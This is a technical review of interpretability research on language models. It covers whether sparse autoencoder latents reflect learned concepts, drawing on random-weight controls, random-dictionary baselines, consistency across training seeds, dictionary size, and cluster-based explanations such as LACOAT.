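| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before training | Each token has one fixed vector |
| Noise control | The token vectors, drawn anew at every occurrence | The trained layers |

Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents from each SAE. It then used each description to judge whether the latent was active on the marked tokens in a passage. The auto-interpretability score is the probability that a correctly marked passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

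In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions was narrower in larger models. The SAEs also reconstructed the hidden representations of random models about as well as those of trained ones, and often much better than those of the noise control. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text.

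A further test on Pythia-1B suggests that the auto-interpretability score depends little on SAE quality. The standard SAEs had 64 latents for every dimension of the hidden representation and kept 32 active per token. SAEs with two latents per dimension and four active per token gave clearly worse reconstructions but similar auto-interpretability scores. However, SAEs trained on only a million tokens scored much lower at the later layers, so the score reflects some failures.

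Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies that did find a difference between trained and random models. In one, auto-interpretability scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones. In the other, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many of its concepts, such as the meaning of a rare word, are already sparse in the input.

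### Latents for words and latents for meanings

The average scores hide a difference in what the latents respond to. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If p_t is token t's share of the latent's total activity in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t.

A latent active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as we would expect if later latents depend more on meaning and less on particular words. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise with depth.

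High entropy alone doesn't indicate a concept, because the latents in the noise control had the highest entropy but made no sense. Entropy is more useful as evidence when combined with auto-interpretability. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained version also had latents that responded to many tokens and matched their descriptions well.

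The published examples show how a latent that responds to a single word can be mistaken for one that represents a concept. At layer 20 of a model with random weights and random embeddings, one latent responded most strongly to "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". Llama described it as a latent for people or bodies with authority over something. Another latent, at layer 12 of a random model with trained embeddings, was active on "small" in all three of its published examples. Its description mentions adjectives of size, but the examples give no evidence that "large" or "tiny" would activate it. By contrast, a latent at layer 8 of the trained model was active on "Development" in three passages about "Economic Development", so it may depend on the previous word as well as the current one.

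### Why random layers leave words recognisable

In every random version, a token has the same vector each time it occurs. The residual stream carries this vector forward, and the random layers transform it the same way every time, apart from the effects of context. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "Stark" even if the model has learned nothing. The noise control gives "Stark" a new vector at each occurrence, and its scores fall to about chance, although its layers are fully trained.

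Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why SAEs fit random models so well. One is that the input already has the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and random layers preserve it. Suppose a vector x is a sum of a few directions out of many, so that x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

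The directions change from D to WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so an SAE could still find a sparse description.

The other possibility is that random layers create or strengthen such structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network and trained SAEs on its output. The SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely when the input was unstructured noise as when it was a sum of sparse features. Passing word vectors through a random network also made them easier to describe sparsely. Both explanations have some support, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in full transformers.

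### Labelled tasks give a wider gap

In *SAEBench*, a set of standard tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found clearer differences between trained and random models. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, once with its final weights and once with its initial random weights. They also trained probes directly on the hidden representations to recognise things such as a person's profession, the language of a text or the topic of a news story. These probes were 94% accurate on the trained model and 84% on the random one.

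If guessing would score 50%, the classifiers scored 34 points above chance on the random model and 44 on the trained one. They use the average vector over a whole text, which in a random model probably still reflects which words the text contains, and words such as "nurse" or "goal" help a lot in these tasks. Training still made a large difference to the error rate, which fell from 16% to 6%.

The 94% and 84% measure what a probe can read from the hidden representations, not what the SAEs found. On sparse probing, where the classifier may use only one or a few latents, the trained model's SAEs did significantly better than the random model's. The random model's SAEs did no better than individual entries of the hidden representation, or even did worse. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the random model's SAEs did not capture meaningful abstract features. Sparse probing therefore detects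 a difference between the trained and random models that auto-interpretability scores mostly don't show.

Auto-interpretability scores were only slightly higher for the trained model, close to what Heap and colleagues found. Karvonen and colleagues suggest their scoring method may explain part of the remaining difference, because their judge predicts which passages activate a latent and doesn't check marked tokens. But Heap and colleagues also tried this kind of scoring and again found similar results for trained and random models.

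Two other tests gave conflicting results. The first starts with a classifier trained on texts in which, for example, all professors are men and all nurses are women. Researchers remove the latents most closely linked to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at telling the professions apart. The trained model's SAEs did better on this test. In the second, researchers remove the latents linked to one class and check whether only the classifier for that class becomes less accurate. The random model's SAEs scored higher, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that this comparison is misleading because the random model's classifiers were less accurate to begin with.

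*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives further reason to distrust both tests. With 500 latents removed, the scores got worse as an SAE trained longer. A measure that gives better scores to less trained SAEs on the same model can't establish whether trained models contain more concepts than random ones.

### Random dictionaries on a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE in three baselines. The first fixes the latents' directions at random values and trains only the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. The second also trains the directions, but keeps each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The third fixes the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active, at random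 values and trains only the activation thresholds and the directions.

The abstract reports that these baselines match fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can change one fact without changing others. For example, replacing some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

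No single baseline achieved all three scores. The results below are for SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which 160 were active per token on average, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

| Version of the SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing (one latent) | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions within 0.80 of a random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Directions within 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
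| Directions within 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Fixed directions, drawn uniformly | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Fixed directions, drawn to match the data's spread | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The sparse probing score of 0.69 comes from an SAE with fixed directions, and the causal editing score of 0.73 comes from one whose directions could move. In sparse probing with one latent, the fully trained SAE scored 0.721 and the SAE with fixed directions scored 0.692. That gap of 0.029 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin gives as the smallest reliable difference between two SAEs scored once each. With five latents, the fully trained SAE led more clearly, by 0.849 to 0.797.

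The causal editing scores make the trained SAEs and the baselines look closer than they are. Each score is the average of success in changing the intended fact and success in leaving other facts unchanged. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and about 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that, while the SAEs with fixed directions scored only 0.05 or 0.06 above it. At layer 19, and at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.54, including the fully trained ones. The baselines matched trained SAEs there mainly because the edits hardly worked with any version.

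The fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. With only three training runs each, the remaining comparisons don't show that the SAEs were equal. It is therefore more accurate to call the baselines "competitive" than "matching".

### How much a nearly fixed direction can learn

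The baseline with movable directions gave the best results on interpretability and causal editing, but it is a weak null because its latents can still learn a lot. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and f the direction of a real concept, both of length 1 and at right angles. The vector

v = 0.8r + 0.6f

also has length 1. Its cosine similarity to r is 0.8, so the rule allows it, and its similarity to f is 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

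Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given concept's direction having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to any starting point is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out close alignment by luck, but the directions align with concepts partly by learning. Even a direction that must keep a similarity of 0.95 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.31 to the concept. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 as the limit tightened, and to 0.562 when the directions could not move at all, so this small freedom seems to matter. Sparse probing scores with one latent did not follow this pattern, which suggests that they hardly depend on learning the directions.

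Interpretability scores need similar caution because they measure whether a description predicts when a latent is active, which the encoder controls. An SAE with fixed or nearly fixed directions still has a trained encoder, so it may have learned to detect real concepts. An SAE with a fixed encoder is a better baseline for interpretability, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 (guessing gives 0.5). Even so, some of those latents had sensible descriptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar when they showed annotators sentences selected by random directions in BERT.

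Results from random dictionaries and random models therefore support different conclusions. If a random direction in Gemma responds to expressions of kindness, Gemma's representations may well contain that concept, because Gemma is trained. The result weakens only the claim that a readable latent is one of the units Gemma uses. But a readable latent in a random model can't reflect anything the model learned.

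### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so they had the right size and sparsity to find every feature.

When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about two thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to it. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each data point, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK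 recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

This is direct evidence that an SAE can reconstruct data well with the wrong directions. But the recovery rates may not apply to language models. Random directions overlap more in 100 dimensions, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.1, so the features interfere more than they would in Gemma's larger space. The artificial features were also independent, while real features occur in related groups. TopK's advantage disappeared on Gemma, where its random baselines were again competitive with the trained version.

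### The control that cluster studies need

The cluster studies by Dalvi and colleagues and by Sajjad and colleagues used only trained models, so we can't tell from their figures how many clusters would have matched human categories without training. To test this directly, researchers could run the same sentences through BERT and through copies with random weights, cluster the representations from each in the same way, and compare how many clusters match human categories.

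The random copies would probably not score zero. Both studies average the vectors of a word's pieces, so words that share a piece start out similar even if every piece has a random vector. Suppose "hopeful" and "useful" each consist of two pieces and share "ful". If the pieces' vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the two averages have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while words with no shared piece have a similarity of 0. A clustering algorithm could then produce suffix clusters from a random model, and some would also match a part of speech. This matters most for multilingual models such as XLM-R, which had many suffix clusters.

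A second control would cluster word embeddings without context, to find out which clusters are already present before the layers process them. Dalvi and colleagues and Sajjad and colleagues came close to this by clustering the embedding layer. Fewer clusters matched grammatical tags there than in BERT's middle layers, which suggests that the layers add something. However, random attention also mixes in neighbouring words, so "train" would get different vectors after "the" and after "to" even in a random model. Researchers would need a model with trained embeddings and random layers, like the one Heap and colleagues built, to separate learned use of context from this mixing.

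The size of the random weights matters too. If they are very small, each layer adds almost nothing, so every layer looks like the embeddings. For a similar reason, Heap and colleagues gave their random models weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. They found that these models resembled the trained model more closely than the step 0 models did. A cluster study could do the same with 19 random copies, the smallest number that allows p to reach 0.05.

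Studies of persistence also need this control, because clusters can persist in a random model. Suppose a word's embedding has length 1 and each of nine layers adds a random vector of length 1/3, at right angles to everything before it. The final vector has length √2 and still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the embedding. Two occurrences of "Monday" that received unrelated additions would have a similarity of 0.5, while unrelated words would stay near 0. The occurrences of "Monday" would therefore group together at all nine layers. A trained model might show less overlap between layers than this random one, if its layers reorganise words by meaning. The informative clusters are those that persist in the trained model but not in its random copies.

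## Do repeated runs and other methods return the same concepts?

If a dictionary's latents are units that the language model uses, independent attempts to find them should find the same ones. The model stays the same, so any difference between two dictionaries comes from how researchers made them. A latent that appears in only one dictionary could be an accident of training, or a real concept that the other attempt missed.

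### Pairing the latents of two runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights.

Paulo and Belrose compared two runs by pairing the latents of one run one-to-one with those of the other, much as SAE Match does for two layers. They chose the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings matched it to the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7.

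Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with about 32,000 latents each, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Longer training raised the overlap, while adding latents or letting more of them be active at once lowered it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older activity penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs did. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found more than 90% of latents in common.

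Paulo and Belrose then compared runs from nine seeds on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, would have no counterpart. So latents differ greatly in how likely they are to recur.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division among the latents of 96 SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close counterpart in about 75% of the other runs. But many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. The average is higher than in the Pythia experiment partly because these SAEs had half as many latents and the researchers compared only decoder directions.

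### What the unshared latents contain

Many latents that appear in only one run make sense to a reader. Paulo and Belrose list one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had an auto-interpretability score of 0.865 (guessing gives 0.5). The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. They chose their examples for this contrast, so the examples don't show how common such latents are. Latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average.

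Because some readable latents appear in only one run, a single SAE can't show that a model lacks a concept. Some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie, but a list that changes with the random seed can't guarantee this. A good description doesn't prove that an unshared latent is a concept the other run missed, since SAEs trained on models with random weights also produce readable latents.

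Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unshared latents matter. They called a latent stable if it recurred in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it recurred in at most 5%. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings more often than descriptions of stable latents did (38.9% vs. 11.3%) and phrases less often (4.1% vs. 32.0%).

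Unstable latents may still describe something real. Suppose one run has latents along the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

Each set consists of three directions at right angles, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the highest cosine similarity between any two latents from different runs is 2/3, which is below the 0.7 threshold, so no latent from one run would match a latent from the other.

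Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents in GPT-2 were concentrated in a region that was similar across runs. In artificial data with known features, SAEs could recover the region that the features occupied without recovering the features themselves. Disagreement between runs therefore doesn't prove that a model has no units of its own. But the shared region in GPT-2 was large, with an effective size of about 60% of the available dimensions. A random region of that size would contain, on average, about 60% of a direction's squared length, so agreement on the region is much weaker evidence than agreement on individual latents would be.

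### Agreement that comes from a shared start

Two dictionaries can also agree because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma 2 collection had the same random seed. They conclude that the matches Balagansky and colleagues found between layers probably depend on the shared seed. Training doesn't have to move a latent far from its starting direction, so latents at two layers that started out the same could stay similar.

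The shared seed weakens the evidence for persistent directions from those SAEs, but it can't explain all the matches, because the SAEs for Gemma 2's early layers had the same seed and still matched poorly. Repeating the comparison with a different seed at each layer would show how many of the matches between later layers remain.

A similar problem affects attempts to make SAEs more stable. Archetypal SAEs tie each latent's direction to examples in the data, which was meant to reduce disagreement between runs. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports, citing a companion study, that their apparent stability came from a shared initialization rather than the tie to the data. The paper's own method makes the encoder and decoder less independent of each other, which increased agreement between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs.

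### Small dictionaries miss concepts and large ones combine them

Changing the size of the dictionary raises another difficulty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of units as canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (its units don't break down into smaller ones).

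To test completeness, Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same layer. Suppose a hidden representation has a component of 3 along a "coffee" direction. If the smaller SAE has no coffee latent, adding one that contributes 3 improves the reconstruction. If the smaller SAE already contributes 3, the total becomes 6 and the reconstruction gets worse. They call latents that add missing content "novel latents" and those that duplicate existing content "reconstruction latents". They can still add a reconstruction latent if they remove its counterparts from the smaller SAE.

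The researchers trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On tokens that activated the "make sure" latent, the smallest SAE's squared error was 0.59 higher than on other tokens, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, and these showed a similar pattern on average. The smallest SAE was therefore missing some content and not just representing it more coarsely.

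A larger dictionary can combine concepts as well as add missing ones. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. An SAE with room for nine could instead learn one latent for each combination, such as "blue square". The usual sparsity penalty favours this because it increases with total activity. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, activating both at strength 1 gives a total activity of 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can produce the same vector with an activity of √2, or about 1.41.

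To look for such combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split a latent for rugby into parts that included sports, references to Ireland and words beginning with R.

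The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, far more than chance. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best four out of 2,304 random directions would typically explain less than a tenth of another random direction. When GPT-4o-mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time. The four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general subject would often have been enough to choose correctly.

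Almost half the variance remained unexplained, so the "Einstein" direction may contain something the parts leave out. Splitting the direction also doesn't show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts. The model could store facts about him as a unit whose direction happens to resemble the directions for other scientists and other Germans.

Even so, the results give reason to doubt that larger SAEs will arrive at a canonical list. Increasing the size fills gaps in the dictionary but also encourages latents that combine several concepts. SAEs of different sizes then give different lists, and no size tested gave a list that was both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist. They still consider SAEs useful and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

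### Measuring and improving consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, reply that disagreement between runs depends on choices that researchers can improve. They propose reporting a consistency score alongside reconstruction and sparsity. For two dictionaries with n latents each and directions aᵢ and bⱼ, the score is

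PW-MCC = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ · b_π(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖b_π(i)‖).

This score is the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, under the best one-to-one pairing of latents. If three pairs have similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, the score is 0.70, even though one latent has no close counterpart. So a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur, and it isn't directly comparable with the 30% that Paulo and Belrose report.

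Song and colleagues trained seven SAE designs on 500 million tokens. The SAEs had 16,384 latents for Pythia-160M and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. Four of the designs gave these scores:

| SAE design | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard ReLU | 0.47 | 0.57 |

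For each design, the researchers tried several levels of sparsity and reported the highest consistency score. These scores therefore reflect tuning for consistency, and an SAE trained for another purpose may score lower.

TopK SAEs were the most consistent in this comparison, while Paulo and Belrose found them less consistent than ReLU SAEs. The studies used different measures, dictionary sizes and amounts of training, so neither ranking is a fixed property of the designs. Dead latents, which are almost never active, probably account for part of the difference. The standard SAEs on Pythia had many of them, and a latent that learns almost nothing is unlikely to match across runs. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), which adopts Paulo and Belrose's criterion, uses a filter to identify collapsed latents. Including or excluding such latents can change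 a study's result considerably.

Consistency also varies among the latents in a dictionary. In the TopK SAEs for Pythia, pairs of latents in the rarest group had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group. Song and colleagues warn that researchers who prefer consistent latents could overlook rare but important concepts, such as those connected with minority groups or less common languages.

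Song and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect agreement under ideal conditions. Suppose every data point combines exactly k features and the data contain enough different combinations. Any two TopK SAEs must then learn the same directions, apart from their order and scale, if both reconstruct the data almost perfectly and correctly recover how active each feature is in each combination. SAEs for real language models leave substantial errors, and nobody can check whether the data contain the necessary combinations. Song and colleagues accept that their scores for language models are evidence of approximate consistency and don't guarantee that the SAEs found the right features.

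Their artificial data show that different runs can recover the true features well and still disagree with each other. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the dictionaries scored only 0.77 against each other. The spare latents gave each run several acceptable ways to describe the same data. When the number of latents equalled the number of features, the two scores tracked each other closely, but nobody knows how many features a language model has.

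Runs can also be consistent without learning the right features. If every run learned the nine latents for coloured shapes, the consistency score would be 1, although the imagined model represents only three colours and three shapes. Two SAEs trained identically with the same seed would also score 1. As with stable clusters, a high score shows that the procedure is repeatable under the conditions tested. Song and colleagues acknowledge that consistent latents can still give unfaithful explanations. Their score is more useful for ruling out claims, because a study that depends on one latent is hard to trust if that latent disappears with a new seed.

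### A method that doesn't use hidden representations

Runs of the same method can share its biases, so agreement between methods that use different information is stronger evidence. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) looks for groups of tokens by measuring how prediction errors change when the model's weights vary slightly, instead of by clustering hidden representations.

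For each token in its context, they calculated a susceptibility for every component C of the model, such as an attention head:

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

The researchers sampled w, a slightly altered set of weights, from near the trained weights, favoring those that still predict text well. φ_C is the rise in the model's average error when only component C changes, ℓ is the error on the chosen token, and L is the average error. A strongly negative χ means that changing C tends to harm the prediction of this token more than predictions in general. Tokens with similar χ values across all components depend on those components in similar ways.

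Gordon and colleagues did this for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M, a very small model with 32 components in this analysis. They connected each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups with many connections inside the group and few outside it. The algorithm found 510 clusters. Unlike the methods in the BERT studies, it didn't require a fixed number of clusters, and it could leave tokens in the dense middle of the data ungrouped.

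Some clusters separated uses of the same token, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one that marks italics. Others grouped different words with a similar function, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would". When the researchers replaced their sampling method with plain random noise, they found only 288 clusters, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer separated. The finer clusters therefore depend on how the model's errors respond to its weights. The noise test still used the trained model, so testing a model with random weights would be a further control.

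Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with SAE latents from layers 2 to 4 of Pythia-70M, because no SAEs were available for Pythia-14M. A latent matched a cluster if it was unusually active, compared with other positions in the same passage, on at least 80% of the tokens sampled from the cluster. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching latents were unusually active on less than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters, so they weren't just active everywhere.

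The methods agree even though they start from different measurements, but the agreement is limited. The three SAEs had 98,304 latents in total, so even if every cluster matched a different latent, more than 99% of the latents would have no matching cluster. Many clusters also contain only occurrences of a single token, such as the exponent "2", and a latent that detects only that token could match. A stricter test would compare the cluster with other occurrences of the same token. For a cluster of asterisks used as multiplication signs, it would check whether the latent is active on those asterisks and inactive on ones that mark italics.

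The comparison is also between two models trained on the same text, so agreement could reflect patterns in the text that any reasonable method would detect rather than shared internal units. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate, partly because their method puts each token in at most one cluster, while several SAE latents are active on each token. Clusters from Pythia-14M stayed better separated than random groups in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but clustering those larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters.

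### Is any level of detail privileged?

Some disagreement may arise because no single level of detail is correct. German footballers are a subset of footballers, who are a subset of athletes, and a hierarchical clustering could return any of these groups, depending on where the researcher cuts the tree. SAEs of different sizes can also divide the same concept differently. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, that split into three in a larger SAE. The three responded to letters, digits and encoded text respectively.

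Two runs can also divide the same group in different ways. Suppose f, g and k are orthogonal unit vectors that stand for "footballer", "German" and "goalkeeper". One SAE learns a latent for German footballers along f + g, while another learns a latent for goalkeepers along f + k. These two directions have a cosine similarity of 1/2, so the pairing test would count neither latent as shared, even though both describe real groups of footballers and a German goalkeeper belongs to both.

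Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest treating the search for features as a search for useful ways to divide the space of representations into categories, which can then be divided again. Some divisions are still better than others. At any level of detail, a cluster of footballers and kitchen utensils would need other evidence that the model groups them.

One level of detail may still be best for explaining a particular behaviour. If a model continues a list of athletes in the same way whatever their sport, "athlete" is detailed enough to explain the continuation. If it has to predict which national team a player will join, "footballer" is too broad, and the explanation needs a narrower concept such as "German footballer". The same model could use both distinctions, so explanations of different outputs may need different levels of detail.

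## Do discovered concepts explain what the model does?

Explaining an output through a concept means claiming that the model produced the output because it represented the input in a certain way. A readable label for the concept can't establish this, because a model may contain information that doesn't affect what it does.

### What an explanation needs beyond a label

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of such an explanation. BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT treated the noun "waltzes" as a verb.

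Harding draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for testing such claims. First, the hidden representations must carry information about the property, in this case the part of speech. Second, the model must use that information to perform its task. Third, a representation must be able to misrepresent the input, for example by representing a noun as a verb.

Testing whether representations contain information about a property is easiest, because it only requires training a probe that predicts the property from the representations of new inputs. Clusters that match human categories are also evidence of this information.

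To test whether a model uses the information it encodes about a property, a researcher has to change the representation. Harding divides the network into a part that produces a representation h and a part that turns h into an output. The researcher then reduces the information h carries about the property, leaves h otherwise unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse.

Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the property from h, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins. An intervention a counts as reducing the information only if, for every accurate probe g that could plausibly resemble the later layers' way of reading it,

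H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)),

where H is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the probe's answer. If a probe gives "waltzes" a 95% chance of being a verb and a 5% chance of being a noun, the entropy is about 0.29 bits. If the intervention makes both equally likely, the entropy rises to 1 bit, the maximum for two options.

Intervening on one concept without changing anything else is also difficult. To choose between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about "the man with the children", BERT may need to represent both the grammatical number of each noun and the structure of the sentence. If an intervention on number also damages the information about structure, a worse prediction doesn't show that BERT used number.

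A failed intervention can also mislead. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers often assume a concept is represented by one direction in one layer, and that this direction stays the same across contexts. If a concept has several representations, removing one may leave the output unchanged even though the model uses the concept.

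Misrepresentation matters because people often want to explain errors. If BERT rejected the sentence because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, changing the representation to a noun's should lead BERT to accept the sentence. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a related case in which a network follows a simple algorithm except on a few inputs. If the network treats two different inputs as the same, it misrepresents them, which helps explain its wrong answer.

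*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a different list of conditions for representation, which doesn't include misrepresentation. The internal state must carry exploitable information about a feature, exploiting that information must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printer's, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the traveller's route doesn't depend on the ink.

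### How LACOAT builds an explanation

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) used clusters to explain individual predictions. Its method, LACOAT (Latent Concept Attribution), first uses the hierarchical algorithm from the earlier BERT study to cluster the hidden representations of words in a model's training data.

LACOAT uses integrated gradients to find the tokens in a new sentence that most influence the model's prediction. This method moves from a vector of zeros to the token's actual vector in 500 small steps and adds up the effect of each step on the predicted label's score. LACOAT keeps the top tokens that together account for half of the total influence. A linear classifier then assigns each token to a cluster, and ChatGPT describes what the cluster has in common with the sentence.

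Yu, Dalvi and colleagues withheld the model's prediction from ChatGPT. When they tried including it, ChatGPT explained how the predicted label fitted the sentence and the cluster, even when the label was wrong.

In one LACOAT example, a model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech labelled "deputy" a noun in a sentence where it was an adjective. LACOAT assigned the word to a cluster that contained both nouns and adjectives. The researchers suggest that the model hadn't learned to distinguish the two in this case. ChatGPT's description of the cluster wrongly called all the words nouns.

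The mixed cluster is a plausible clue to why the model mislabeled "deputy", but it doesn't establish the cause. The model's boundary between nouns and adjectives could run through the cluster. If the model labels most of the cluster's other adjectives correctly, the mixture doesn't explain the error. Counting the errors on those adjectives would be an easy check.

When the model classifies whole sentences, the explanation changes from layer to layer. For one negative film review, RoBERTa's most influential word at layer 0 belonged to a cluster of comparative and superlative adjectives, some favourable and some not. At layer 6, the cluster contained mostly negative adjectives and adverbs. At the last layer, the most influential token was the special token that represents the whole input, so its cluster consisted of similar reviews.

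In RoBERTa, 95% of these last-layer clusters consisted almost entirely of either positive or negative reviews. Learning that a review belongs to a negative cluster therefore adds little to the predicted label "negative", although the other reviews in the cluster may suggest what kind of criticism the model responds to.

### Testing LACOAT's explanations

LACOAT can also assign a token to the wrong cluster. Yu, Dalvi and colleagues tested its linear classifier on tokens whose clusters they already knew. For BERT on film reviews, accuracy fell from 100% in the lowest layers to 68% in the last. The correct cluster was among the classifier's top five predictions 94% of the time, so the errors probably involve neighbouring clusters.

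Four annotators then assessed the explanations of 50 predictions. In their combined ratings, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases. ChatGPT's description helped in only 17, and they judged it accurate in 22. However, the helpfulness ratings don't show that an explanation was correct, since a wrong explanation can also seem helpful.

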